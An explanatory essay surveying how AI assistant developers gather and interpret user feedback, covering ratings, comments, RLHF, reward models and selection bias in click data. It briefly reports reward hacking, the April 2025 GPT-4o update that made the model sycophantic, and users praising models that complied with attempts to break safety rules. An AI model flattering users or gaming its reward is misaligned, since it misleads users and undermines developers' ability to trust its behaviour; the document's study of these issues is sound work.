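# Learning what users want from deployed AI assistants through aggregated feedback

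## How a user's reaction becomes a change in the assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are conversational programs that run on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. The companies behind them release new versions several times a year and decide what to change partly from user feedback on the previous version. User feedback is any signal about an assistant's output that comes from the people who use it, rather than from annotators paid by the company to judge answers.

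Explicit feedback is a judgment the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down, a choice between two answers or a written comment. Implicit feedback is a judgment the company infers from what the user does next. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives time on the page, a closed tab and a repeated question as examples. Implicit feedback is plentiful because it requires no effort from the user, but it is hard to interpret. A closed tab can mean that the user gave up or that the answer was all they needed.

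### One thumbs-down

Suppose a user asks an assistant to cut a cover letter to one page, the reply leaves out the one job the application depends on, and the user clicks thumbs-down. Under the consumer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic stores the entire conversation around the rated reply for up to five years, along with any custom style or preferences the user had set. It removes the link to the user's ID before using the record, does not combine it with the user's other conversations, and may then use it for analysis, research and training. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation when a user rates a reply, even if the user has opted out of training.

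The cover-letter complaint changes nothing on its own, because the user might have misread the reply or hit the wrong button. The company looks at the share of replies that get a thumbs-down, how that share varies by type of request, and whether it has risen since the last version. The shares are small. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed the records of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022. Users gave a thumbs-up to a little over 2 percent of its messages and a thumbs-down to about as many.

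More than nine in ten messages carry no rating, which is a large part of why developers build a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would judge an output. It can score every reply, including unrated ones and ones nobody has seen yet. Xu and colleagues tested how much this matters on a small version of BlenderBot. Training it directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings raised the share of replies that an automatic scorer rated good only from 83.3 percent to 85.1 percent. When they first trained a reward model on those ratings and used it to label the chatbot's messages, the share reached 89.5 percent. The automatic scorer was itself a reward model, so I trust the direction of that result more than its size.

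### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known way of turning such scores into behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. After its initial training, a language model continues text, so it may answer a question and then ramble on like a web page. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI describe a three-step remedy that used about 40 contractors.

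The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model to give higher scores to the answers people would prefer. Finally, the language model answered more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to write answers that score higher. A penalty kept the language model close to how it was at the start of this step. Without a restraint like this, a model can raise its score without writing answers people would prefer, which is known as reward hacking.

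The contractors preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

Lambert argues that RLHF works partly because it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. RLHF is now only one of the methods developers use after initial training. They also train models to imitate good answers, and they use reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the result, as in mathematics. Human judgment matters most where no program can do this, such as in deciding what to keep in a cover letter.

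### Annotators and users

The people who judged the answers in that project had not asked the questions, so they had to guess what the author of each prompt wanted. An annotator looking at the shortened cover letter would see a tidy page and might not realize that the wrong job had been cut. The annotators also followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their model reflects the preferences of those researchers and of a small group of contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. Even within that group, two contractors agreed on the better answer only about 73 percent of the time.

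In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a Meta model partly on users' heart reactions. They argue that annotators follow the researchers' idea of a good answer, while real users have goals and circumstances that no guideline anticipates. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) raises the same concern about paid crowdworkers and adds that paying people for judgments does not scale.

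There is now some direct evidence that users notice problems that models don't detect. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected users' complaints and corrections from real conversations and kept those that would apply to anyone asking the same question (a little under half). They then had models revise the faulty answers with and without seeing the complaint. The larger model addressed the problem in 70 percent of cases without the complaint and 89 percent with it. For a smaller model, the rate rose from 26 to 53 percent.

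An AI judge chose between the two revisions in cases where only the one that drew on the complaint had solved the problem. It picked the right one 34 percent of the time for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller. This matters because many developers now use AI judges where they once used paid people.

These figures need some care because "solved" means that the revision addressed the user's remark, which favours a model that has read the remark. On the real conversations, the automatic check also agreed only weakly with a human reader. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran a cleaner test on answers with planted errors, where the check agreed well with people. Results still improved, from 86 to 96 percent for the larger model and from 43 to 78 percent for the smaller. I think the finding is sound for typed remarks, but a bare thumbs-down carries much less information.

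Per rating, users are a worse source of training data than annotators. Xu and colleagues trained one reward model on about 94,000 thumbs from users, and it classified 80.7 percent of test messages correctly. They trained another on about 23,000 judgments by crowdworkers, and it reached 88.8 percent. Crowdworkers also supplied the correct answers for the test, which must explain some of the gap. Training on both sources, after cleaning the users' data, did slightly better than either alone, at 89.2 percent.

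Meta has more recently taken a similar approach with the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained annotators provide the main reward for the models behind these characters. Users' reactions have a supporting role because they stay noisy even after extensive filtering.

### Deciding what to release

A company can also use the cover-letter complaint without training on it, as part of the results it considers when deciding whether to launch a version. The usual method is an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at random and compares the results. Because users don't choose their version, a clear difference between two large groups comes from the version and not from the kind of person using it. At Meta, each group typically gets 10 percent of the traffic for a week. Nie and colleagues then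 compare how regularly people in each group engage with the characters and how much the active users use them. Seven of the eight versions they deployed after the public launch in July 2024 did better on both measures.

A week is short, so companies also track retention, the share of users who are still active after a set time. Han and colleagues count a user as retained if they are active between the eighth and fourteenth day after their first. A first-day thumbs-down rate that was ten percentage points higher was associated with 7 percent lower odds of retention. The correlation is modest, but it suggests that the clicks are related to whether people find the product worth returning to.

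In April 2025, both uses of the thumbs-down went wrong in the same update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among several other changes. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

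The launch tests did not catch the problem. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company sided with the users. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April.

### What people say, choose and endorse

The users in that test did like the new version. Whether they wanted it depends on which of at least three meanings of "want" is meant.

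A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked, as when a student asks for blunt criticism of a short story. A revealed preference is what a person's choices suggest they want. Shown two sets of comments, one severe and one warm, the student picks the warm one. A reflective preference is what a person would endorse after thinking it over or seeing how things turned out. A month later a magazine rejects the story for the faults the severe comments had listed, and the student wishes they had read those comments instead.

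Most of the signals a company can gather cheaply show revealed preferences. A choice between two answers is explicit feedback because the user makes it deliberately, but it records only what the user preferred at that moment. Ouyang and colleagues, aware of this difficulty, cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel's distinctions between instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values, and explain that they aimed at the user's apparent intention "for simplicity". Lambert makes the related point that no one can work out from a record of people's choices alone what ought to be done with it.

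### From clicks on links to clicks on replies

Search engines and recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or product to show, were learning from clicks many years before chatbots learned from users' reactions. Xu and colleagues cite work on web search from 2004 as a precedent for their own. The older systems had an easier job in one respect, because they ranked things that already existed. A chatbot composes its reply, so its developers need a model of what a good reply would be like.

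BlenderBot was an early public attempt to apply the idea to a chatbot. Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022. Users could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and after a thumbs-down they could choose a reason from a short menu. Meta gathered more than 353,000 conversations that users had agreed to share. It used them to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x, in 2023, making replies that a reward model labelled good more likely and those it labelled bad less likely, without reinforcement learning. Human evaluators judged 94.4 percent of BlenderBot 3x's replies good, compared with 85.3 percent for BlenderBot 3.

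*BlenderBot 3* learned in large successive batches rather than message by message, as planned from the start. The assistants discussed here still work in rounds. Nie and colleagues went through fifteen versions between January 2024 and April 2025, and after the launch each round began with fresh conversations from the version then in use. The person with the cover letter will therefore see no difference the next day. Any change will come in a later version and reflect everyone's clicks.

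### Four questions about any such signal

Whether that later version is closer to what users want depends on who reports, what the report measures, how the reports are combined, and whether people report honestly.

In BlenderBot's case, 31 percent of users gave at least one thumbs up or thumbs down. If they differ from the rest, the totals misrepresent users as a whole, an error called selection bias. Some users may also have no thumbs buttons to press, because the owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can switch them off for the whole organisation, according to the business version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*

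A thumbs-up or thumbs-down may also reflect something other than the reply's quality. Nie and colleagues noticed that users tend not to give a thumbs-up when the assistant asks a sensible clarifying question, and tend to give one at the end of a chat, during the thanks and goodbyes. A model trained on such data to get more thumbs-ups will ask fewer questions and flatter users more.

Then someone has to choose an aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many reports into one score or decision. Simple averaging is one such rule, but Ouyang and colleagues doubt that it is always the right one. They suggest that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, the judgments of people from that group might deserve more weight.

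Honesty is the hardest of the four to check from outside. Roughly 30 percent of BlenderBot's participants held adversarial or toxic conversations with it, and some users may submit strategic reports, which are feedback that misstates their views in order to change the result. Xu and colleagues dropped suspect raters, those whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings disagreed too often with a model's predictions, and this raised the reward model's accuracy from 80.7 to 82.0 percent. The filter would also drop honest users with unusual tastes, and it can't recover complaints that users withhold because sending feedback also shares the whole conversation.

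## Ratings, side-by-side choices and comments

The user whose assistant dropped the most important job from a cover letter can complain in several ways, and each gives the company a different record. Most assistants put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under the reply. Clicking one often opens a form with a menu of reasons and a comment box. Sometimes the assistant also shows two replies side by side, and the user can pick one.

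### Thumbs and emoji reactions

A thumbs-down takes one click and records little of the user's opinion, but it can send the company a good deal of context. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, clicking "Good response" or "Bad response" in the Gemini app sends Google the conversation and any personal content that Gemini took from connected apps. (Anthropic leaves out raw content from such connections unless the user has copied it into the chat.) Trained reviewers look at the feedback, and Google keeps what they have reviewed for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. According to Google's *Feedback*, the record in AI Studio, the company's tool for developers, also includes the model and settings used for the reply.

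So the company can see both the original letter and the shortened one, but it can't tell whether the user minded the missing job or the stiff opening sentence, or how serious the fault was for them.

In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) tested feedback buttons with 13 eBay users, who disagreed about whether a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a piece of generated content rated that content or the whole feature. Some users whose test scenario involved a serious problem, such as potentially harmful content, saw the thumbs as a simple vote and looked for another way to report the problem. If people do the same in real products, thumbs-down counts will miss some of the worst failures.

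More elaborate buttons did no better. One participant thought a five-star scale had "too many shades of gray", and people were unsure how a flag next to the thumbs differed from a thumbs-down.

Some messaging apps offer emoji reactions instead, such as the hearts that Han and colleagues used for training at Meta. A heart is harder to interpret than a thumb rating because it can mean that the answer was useful or just that the user likes the character. Users rarely leave hearts, so a missing one means almost nothing.

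Users may click the same button for opposite reasons, even when its label is plain. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes an AI tool that comments on research papers and lets users mark each comment as resolved. Users resolved 24 percent of the comments they had upvoted and 41 percent of those they had downvoted. Some were apparently using the button to dismiss comments they disagreed with. If a company counted every click as a problem fixed, it would count some of its tool's mistakes as successes.

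### Choosing between two answers

A side-by-side choice removes some of this ambiguity because both responses answer the same request. Google occasionally shows AI Studio users two responses, asks which is better, and stores both with the vote. The losing response matters as much as the winning one because a reward model trained on choices learns from the difference between them.

The company also decides when to ask for feedback, though it had less control over this in early ChatGPT. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) documents the interface in May 2023, when users who asked for a new answer could rate it as better, worse or the same as the first. People often ask for a new answer because the first one disappointed them, so these comparisons probably came mostly from requests that had already gone badly. By May 2024, ChatGPT could also show two answers at once.

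However, a choice doesn't show whether either answer is good. If both versions of the cover letter leave out the crucial job, the user picks the one with the better opening, and the record looks the same as a choice between two excellent letters. The user also can't combine parts of the two answers, such as the first half of one and the second half of the other.

### Reasons and comments

A menu of reasons is an easy way to find out what was wrong. A Gemini user who clicks "Bad response", for example, can select "Offensive / Unsafe". But the menu also limits which problems the company learns about. Frik and colleagues examined 40 products with generative AI features, most of them popular, and found that eight had no feedback tool for those features as of March 2025. Where the other 32 had menus, the options always covered the quality of the output, such as accuracy or tone, but only sometimes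 covered harm or bias. Some products put the harm and bias options one level down in the menu, where fewer people would find them.

The labels also caused trouble. They included "Being lazy" and "overactive refusal", and experts at eBay struggled to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". The cover-letter user would also struggle to choose a label, because the reply contains no false statement and fits on one page. In the tests, people were more interested in specific options such as "Left out important info", which describes this user's problem exactly. They found "Not what I was looking for" too vague to add anything to a thumbs-down.

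Most participants were unsure whether they could select more than one reason, or wrongly assumed they couldn't. They might therefore report only one problem with a letter that is both incomplete and badly written.

Only a comment lets the user say that the letter now omits the one job the application depends on. Comments take more effort, though, and small details of the form can discourage people from writing them. Some participants thought a box labelled "Do you have any other feedback?" was only for problems missing from the menu. To others, a box two or three lines high seemed to call for a short answer. Some products make the comment or the reason compulsory. Frik and colleagues advise against this because a user who doesn't feel like explaining may close the form without sending the thumb rating.

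### Feedback that has no button

Cooper and Zafiroglu asked what kinds of participation ChatGPT's interface as a whole allowed. They surveyed 526 users in May 2023 and analysed the interface using Jenny Davis's framework for describing how a design makes some actions easy and others difficult or impossible.

Quick, individual ratings were easy to give. Of the people surveyed, 76 percent had clicked a thumb and 63 percent had compared a new answer with the original, but only 29 percent had written a comment. These shares are weak evidence about ordinary users, because Cooper and Zafiroglu set out to survey people who had given feedback. The 78 respondents who had used none of the three options most often said it was because they didn't know about them.

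Each rating came from one person in one conversation, so users couldn't easily discuss an answer with others before rating it. They also couldn't change a rating, even if they learned a week later that the answer was wrong. People who didn't use ChatGPT couldn't rate its answers, although those answers could still affect them, as when a teacher receives essays written with ChatGPT.

The 152 people who had written comments mostly wanted to make the system work better. Apart from an "other" category, social and ethical concerns were their least common motive, even though OpenAI had asked for reports of harmful outputs when it launched ChatGPT and had run a contest to encourage them. Only 11 percent of the commenters had received any follow-up from OpenAI.

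Cooper and Zafiroglu attribute the shortage of ethical comments to the design of the interface. That is plausible, but their survey can't separate the effect of the buttons from what users care about. Someone who uses ChatGPT for homework or programming will probably see far more wrong answers than harmful ones. The respondents were also young and unusually technical. More than three quarters were under 35, and 41 percent had made serious use of AI or data science tools before ChatGPT.

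Their objection about scope doesn't depend on the survey. Every button in the interface concerns an answer that ChatGPT has already given. A nurse who thinks hospitals shouldn't use it to write discharge notes can't express this by rating a discharge note, however good the form is. Cooper and Zafiroglu want companies to hold ongoing discussions with affected groups about what the technology is for, and suggest workshops in fields such as education and healthcare. They admit that turning the results into development decisions would be hard.

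### Why people write "try again"

People often write very little, even when given a large empty text box. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about what they do when an assistant gets something wrong. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities. The other five, who included school teachers and retired people, had little experience using assistants for complex tasks.

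The interviews were about corrections that users type into the chat. These go to the assistant, and the company learns of them only if it analyses the conversation. Such corrections can become training data, but feedback of this kind appeared in only about 4 percent of a million ChatGPT conversations in a dataset that Sharma and colleagues cite.

They used the philosopher Paul Grice's account of how people cooperate in conversation to sort the difficulties into four barriers. In each case, a failure by the assistant leads the user to give worse feedback or none.

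The barrier of common ground arises when the assistant loses track of the goal, a problem that ten of the 16 mentioned. Restating the goal takes so long that people start a new chat or do the work themselves instead of writing a correction. The barrier of verifiability arises when the assistant invents facts or sources. After asking for a fix, users have to check the whole answer again to see whether it worked, so those in a hurry skim it and move on.

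The barrier of communication is that people can often tell an answer is wrong without being able to explain why, and the assistant rarely asks a question that would help. "I don't have the right adjectives," one participant said. The barrier of informativeness concerns how much information each side provides. The assistant leaves out half of what the user wanted or changes things nobody mentioned, and the user responds only with "try again". Several inexperienced users hadn't known they could correct the assistant.

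Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface with tools for getting past these barriers. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, undo a turn, or compare two versions side by side. They could also open a panel and answer short questions from the model until a vague complaint became a specific instruction. The researchers didn't retrain the underlying model.

Twenty people each completed two writing tasks, such as a fellowship application, using ChatGPT for one and FeedbackGPT for the other, and spent at least 20 minutes on each. The researchers classified every message that contained feedback. On average, 32 percent of a participant's feedback messages referred to the goal of the task with ChatGPT, compared with 58 percent with FeedbackGPT. The share that specified what to change rose from 66 to 91 percent, and the average message grew from 242 to 585 characters.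 The share with clear wording rose only from 78 to 85 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Participants said that FeedbackGPT made feedback easier to give, but nine of the 20 still felt that the burden of getting it right fell on them. Participants rated their productivity and their finished texts almost the same with both systems.

With so few people, the size of these effects is uncertain. Based on the standard errors Sharma and colleagues report, the gain in goal-related feedback could plausibly be between 5 and 47 percentage points. The change in clarity could be between a 10-point fall and a 24-point rise, so the tools may still help with clarity. The gain in specific feedback is more certain, at roughly 16 to 34 points.

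The participants were also volunteers from technology companies and universities, who spent a one-hour session on tasks chosen because they required feedback. They had all the tools at once, so we can't tell from the test which ones helped. People shortening a cover letter at home might never open the panel.

### A form designed with eBay

Frik and colleagues focused on the form that opens after the click. Academic researchers and eBay collaborated on the study, which included detailed assessments by 24 eBay employees, among them designers, engineers and lawyers, as well as the review of 40 products and the user tests.

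Both the employees and the researchers found that companies gave users little reason to respond. On many forms, companies promised to "improve the model", which benefits them more obviously than the user. Few forms explained who would read the feedback or what would happen to it. Without that information, users may fear consequences, which keeps some people silent. Some products showed the privacy notice only after the user's vote had gone through. Giving feedback often took more steps on mobile than on the web, and some mobile versions had no feedback option even though the web version did.

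The prototype had thumb buttons that opened a form with a comment box and eight reasons for a negative rating, all optional. After sending the form, users saw a thank-you message for six seconds, with a link to withdraw the feedback. Many didn't notice the link, though several liked the idea once the researchers pointed it out.

The final guidelines recommend a bold label above the thumbs, six to eight reasons with "Other" at the end, and a separate "Report a problem" option for people who feel a thumbs rating isn't serious enough. They also advise companies to drop or reword reasons that users rarely choose, except those about harm and bias, where even a rare report can be important.

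eBay funded part of the work, employed two of the four authors and edited the manuscript to protect confidential information. Researchers from outside the company planned and ran the user tests, which reduces the worry about bias. A bigger limitation is that 13 people talking their way through a mock-up can reveal what is confusing about a form, but they can't show whether more people would use it or whether the resulting data would make an assistant better. eBay plans to base a new feedback form on the prototype, and live use would at least answer the question about numbers.

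### Who clicks

Ratings are scarce almost everywhere. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 developers over nine weeks as they used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated about 0.6 percent of turns, and those ratings came from 2 percent of conversations. On the tool that reviews research papers, users voted on 2.5 percent of comments.

Users choose when to click, so the rated conversations may not be representative. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs data from Claude, warns that users may click more often when a reply is notably helpful or notably bad. Scarcity alone wouldn't be a serious problem, since a random 1 percent of a million conversations would be an excellent sample.

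If dissatisfied users click more often than satisfied ones, ratings can understate satisfaction. Suppose an assistant has 10,000 users and 80 percent of them are satisfied. If 1 percent of the 8,000 satisfied users click thumbs-up and 4 percent of the 2,000 dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, each group produces 80 clicks. Half of the clicks are then negative, although only a fifth of the users are dissatisfied. If the dissatisfied users also click at a rate of 1 percent, they produce 20 thumbs-down, and 80 percent of the clicks are positive.

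In general, let q be the share of users who are satisfied, a the chance that a satisfied user clicks, and b the chance that a dissatisfied user does. The positive share of the clicks is then

qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

Unless everyone agrees, this equals q only when a and b are the same. The company sees the clicks but not a, b or q, and very different situations can produce identical clicks from 10,000 users:

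| Users who are satisfied | Satisfied users who click | Dissatisfied users who click | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 4% | 80 | 80 |
| 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 80 | 80 |
| 20% | 4% | 1% | 80 | 80 |

Changes over time are easier to interpret than levels. If satisfaction rises from 80 to 85 percent and the click rates stay at 1 percent for satisfied users and 4 percent for dissatisfied ones, the negative share of clicks falls from 50 to 41 percent. This 9-point fall correctly indicates an improvement, but it is nearly twice the real change of 5 points. A new form can also alter the click rates by itself. If an extra compulsory question halves the rate at which dissatisfied users click, the negative share drops from a half to a third even if satisfaction stays at 80 percent.

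### Reweighting the clicks

The standard way to correct for uneven response rates is to estimate each person's chance of responding and give more weight to people who were unlikely to respond. Suppose half of 10,000 users write code and half write letters. Four percent of coders and 1 percent of letter writers leave a rating, whether or not they are satisfied. If 60 percent of coders and 90 percent of letter writers are satisfied, the true average is 75 percent, but only 66 percent of the raw ratings are positive because coders supply 200 of the 250. Counting each coder's rating 25 times and each letter writer's 100 times gives 75 percent.

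This works because the company can see who is coding and how often coders respond. In the earlier example, the chance of responding depended on the opinion itself, which the company can't see unless the person clicks. The company knows only the overall response rate, which is 160 of 10,000 users, or 1.6 percent. If it applies that rate to everyone, every click gets the same weight and the estimate is still 50 percent. The correct weights would be 100 for each thumbs-up and 25 for each thumbs-down, but to calculate them the company would need to know how many of the silent users were satisfied, which is what it was trying to learn. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random".

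Dividing users into finer groups helps only if satisfied and dissatisfied people within each group are equally likely to click. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested how well a correction can work when that condition fails. They used a public dataset of prompts and answers, treated GPT-4's scores as the truth, and simulated users who clicked unevenly. They then sorted the conversations by topic and weighted each topic by its share of all conversations.

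The raw average missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points, depending on how uneven the click rates were. Statistical models with little prior information about those rates missed by 22 to 33 points, and a model that started with rough information about them missed by 4 to 13.

Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a company can get this information from its own feedback channel, by looking at how often thumbs-up arrive and how far thumbs-down outnumber them. The table above gives reason to doubt this, because both figures are identical in all three rows. The information that helped was presumably how much more readily unhappy users click than happy ones. Researchers set that difference themselves in a simulation, but a company would have to find it out.

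They also cite a real deployment, described in their own earlier filing, where quality was 34 percent according to the ratings and 83 percent according to a corrected estimate. For both figures to be right, dissatisfied users would have to be more than nine times as likely to click as satisfied ones. That could be true, but checking it requires the opinions of people who didn't click. A company can try to get those opinions by asking a random sample of users, though some of them won't answer either.

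## Inferring satisfaction from conversations and behaviour

Many people who dislike an answer never click thumbs-down but do send another message. If the assistant leaves a hospital job out of a user's cover letter, for example, the user might write "put the hospital job back". The user means this as an instruction, but the company can also treat it as evidence that the user was dissatisfied with the letter.

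Replies like this are far more common than ratings. Developers using the Google coding assistant that Nam and colleagues studied hardly ever rated an answer, but they sent at least one more message after their first request in about 67 percent of conversations. The other third consisted of a single request, so there was no reply to interpret.

### Five kinds of reply

No company can read millions of conversations by hand, so researchers use language models to label them. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted conversational feedback into five types. One of the three researchers read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million real conversations with 25 language models, and excluded those that were offensive or not in English. The remaining 223 contained 101 pieces of feedback.

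| Type | What the cover-letter user might write | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | "Cut this to one page but keep the hospital job" | 37 |
| Make aware with correction | "No, you dropped the hospital job, put it back" | 18 |
| Make aware without correction | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Ask for clarification | "Are you sure that's everything important?" | 24 |
| Positive feedback | "Thank you!" | 9 |

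All but the last type count as negative, though a request for clarification is a mild complaint at most.

To label the whole collection, they gave Mixtral, an open language model, a description and an example of each type, followed by a conversation. Mixtral had to quote the user's exact words and name the type. A short program then discarded any label whose quoted words did not appear in the user's messages.

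In the conversations that the human reader had labelled, Mixtral marked 134 passages as feedback, and 58 of them were correct, a precision of 43 percent. It found about 58 percent of the real feedback (its recall) and named the correct type in only 38 cases.

Some of these errors are debatable. One user asked how the model worked, got a general answer and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this a request for clarification, while the human reader labelled it a new question.

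The list of types was essential. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed it and asked Mixtral to find any passage that revealed the user's satisfaction, the model marked 693 passages, none of which matched a human label. It often picked the user's original request, which came before there was an answer to judge.

### Why estimates run from 4 percent to nearly all

The low figure comes from Sharma and colleagues, who write that only 3.89 percent of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations contain feedback. They attribute this figure to the dataset described in *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The high figure comes from *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), which labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. From the third message on, more than three quarters contained feedback.

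Part of the gap arises because the percentages are based on different totals. Both datasets draw on WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for their logs. Most of these conversations contain one request and one answer, so the user never replies to the answer. Shi and colleagues exclude them and find feedback in 12.8 percent of 148,715 multi-turn conversations. That is at most 19,029 conversations, far fewer than the 38,992 behind the 3.89 percent, so the two figures are inconsistent even after allowing for the different totals. The 12.8 percent figure is safer to use.

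The groups also define feedback differently. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4 to detect nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as pointing out a factual error. Liu and colleagues used the five types in the table above, so they could count a message like "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as a complaint about the plot.

Whether a message counts as positive or negative can even depend on the definition used. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, and found 17 percent negative, 1 percent positive and 82 percent neutral. When they checked a sample by hand, about one in seven of the neutral messages asked about the previous answer. They treated these questions as mildly positive because asking one suggests that the user is interested. If someone reads an answer about a medicine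 and asks "what about side effects?", one dataset could record that the user was satisfied, while another could record that the user had to ask for missing information.

The choice of conversations matters at least as much. Liu and colleagues took 75 of their 109 conversations from the LMSYS conversations in which the earlier project had already found feedback. They drew the other 34 at random from WildChat, but 29 of those reached a fourth user message, so the sample is heavily skewed towards long conversations. People often keep writing because something still needs fixing. From the fifth message on, all but two of the 111 messages contained feedback.

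Finally, automatic detectors miss much of what human readers find. GPT-4 caught only 48.4 percent of the dissatisfied messages that Shi and colleagues' expert readers found, though 83.3 percent of its flags were correct. Correcting for both errors would multiply the number of dissatisfied messages by about 1.7 (0.833 divided by 0.484), which would raise 13 percent to about 22 percent, still far below 90. On the 109 hand-labelled conversations, Liu and colleagues' detector found 35.9 percent of the feedback.

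| Source | Material | Labelled by | Share with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 148,715 multi-turn conversations | GPT-4 | 12.8% of conversations |
| Peng and colleagues | 10,000 follow-up messages | A language model | 18% of messages |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | 223 multi-turn conversations | One researcher | 35% of conversations |
| Liu and colleagues | 109 conversations, many long or already known to contain feedback | The researchers | 76–99% of messages from the third on |

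A company therefore can't read a complaint rate of 13 percent as 87 percent satisfaction. It can compare this month's rate with last month's if it keeps the detector and the definition fixed and conversations haven't become longer. The labels also help it find out what went wrong. About half of the dissatisfaction that Shi and colleagues' readers found consisted of requests for a revision, while 19 percent concerned factual errors and 7 percent concerned style.

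### Praise for bad answers and complaints about good ones

Praise is rare in all these datasets, and some of it is misleading. Liu and colleagues compared requests whose answers drew praise with requests chosen at random, and an automatic scorer rated the first group slightly more toxic. Reading examples, they found that users tended to praise the assistant for complying with improper requests. In the LMSYS conversations, many of these users were trying to get the model to break its safety rules, and they used praise more to encourage it than to express satisfaction.

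The pattern was weaker in WildChat, where people mostly asked for help with everyday tasks. There, the requests that led to praise were on average the best written, perhaps because users are more impressed by a good answer when the request was clear and demanding.

Users also complain about correct refusals, though these complaints are few. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3 percent of replies in every group they sampled, and were about as common before praise as before complaints. But even a few such complaints can do a lot of damage in training, as Peng and colleagues found when they built a reward model from follow-up messages.

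They had a language model grade each answer by the user's reaction, from 1 for an outright rejection to 4 for explicit satisfaction, and dropped the neutral cases. The reward model learned to estimate the probability that the grade y of an answer x would be above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its score is

R(x) = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3).

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6, which is the grade the model expects on average.

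Among about 186,000 graded answers, the researchers found 572 (about 0.3 percent) in which a user had complained about a justified refusal, and corrected their labels. They then tested the reward model on pairs of answers to sensitive requests, where it should prefer the refusal. The model chose the refusal 90.4 percent of the time with the corrections and 28.5 percent without them.

The correction lowered accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer was the right choice, from 97.0 to 72.0 percent. So the company still has to decide how readily the assistant should refuse, and it can't settle that from the complaints.

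Apart from refusals, the results were encouraging. The larger version of the reward model beat all eight conventional ones it was compared with on a test for bias toward long or polished answers, though it scored lower than most of them on another standard test. For the same amount of data, reward models trained on ten times as many users consistently did better.

### Training on what the complaint says

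A complaint shows that an answer failed, and often why. Liu and colleagues tested whether the reason for the failure is useful for training. They had GPT-4o-mini write replacements for answers that had drawn complaints, either from the original request alone or with the complaint also provided. Then they trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the replacements, using 20,000 conversations each time.

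GPT-4 graded the trained models on two sets of questions. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions that people wrote for the test, and WildBench uses longer, more complex requests from real users.

| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench: request only | MT-Bench: with complaint | WildBench: request only | WildBench: with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
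| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint improved results on the short questions in three of four cases and worsened them on the complex ones in all four. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow such instructions less closely. This is plausible because the model learns to answer the original request as if it had already read a complaint that only came later. In the cover letter example, it might learn to keep important jobs, but it might also learn to add things nobody asked for.

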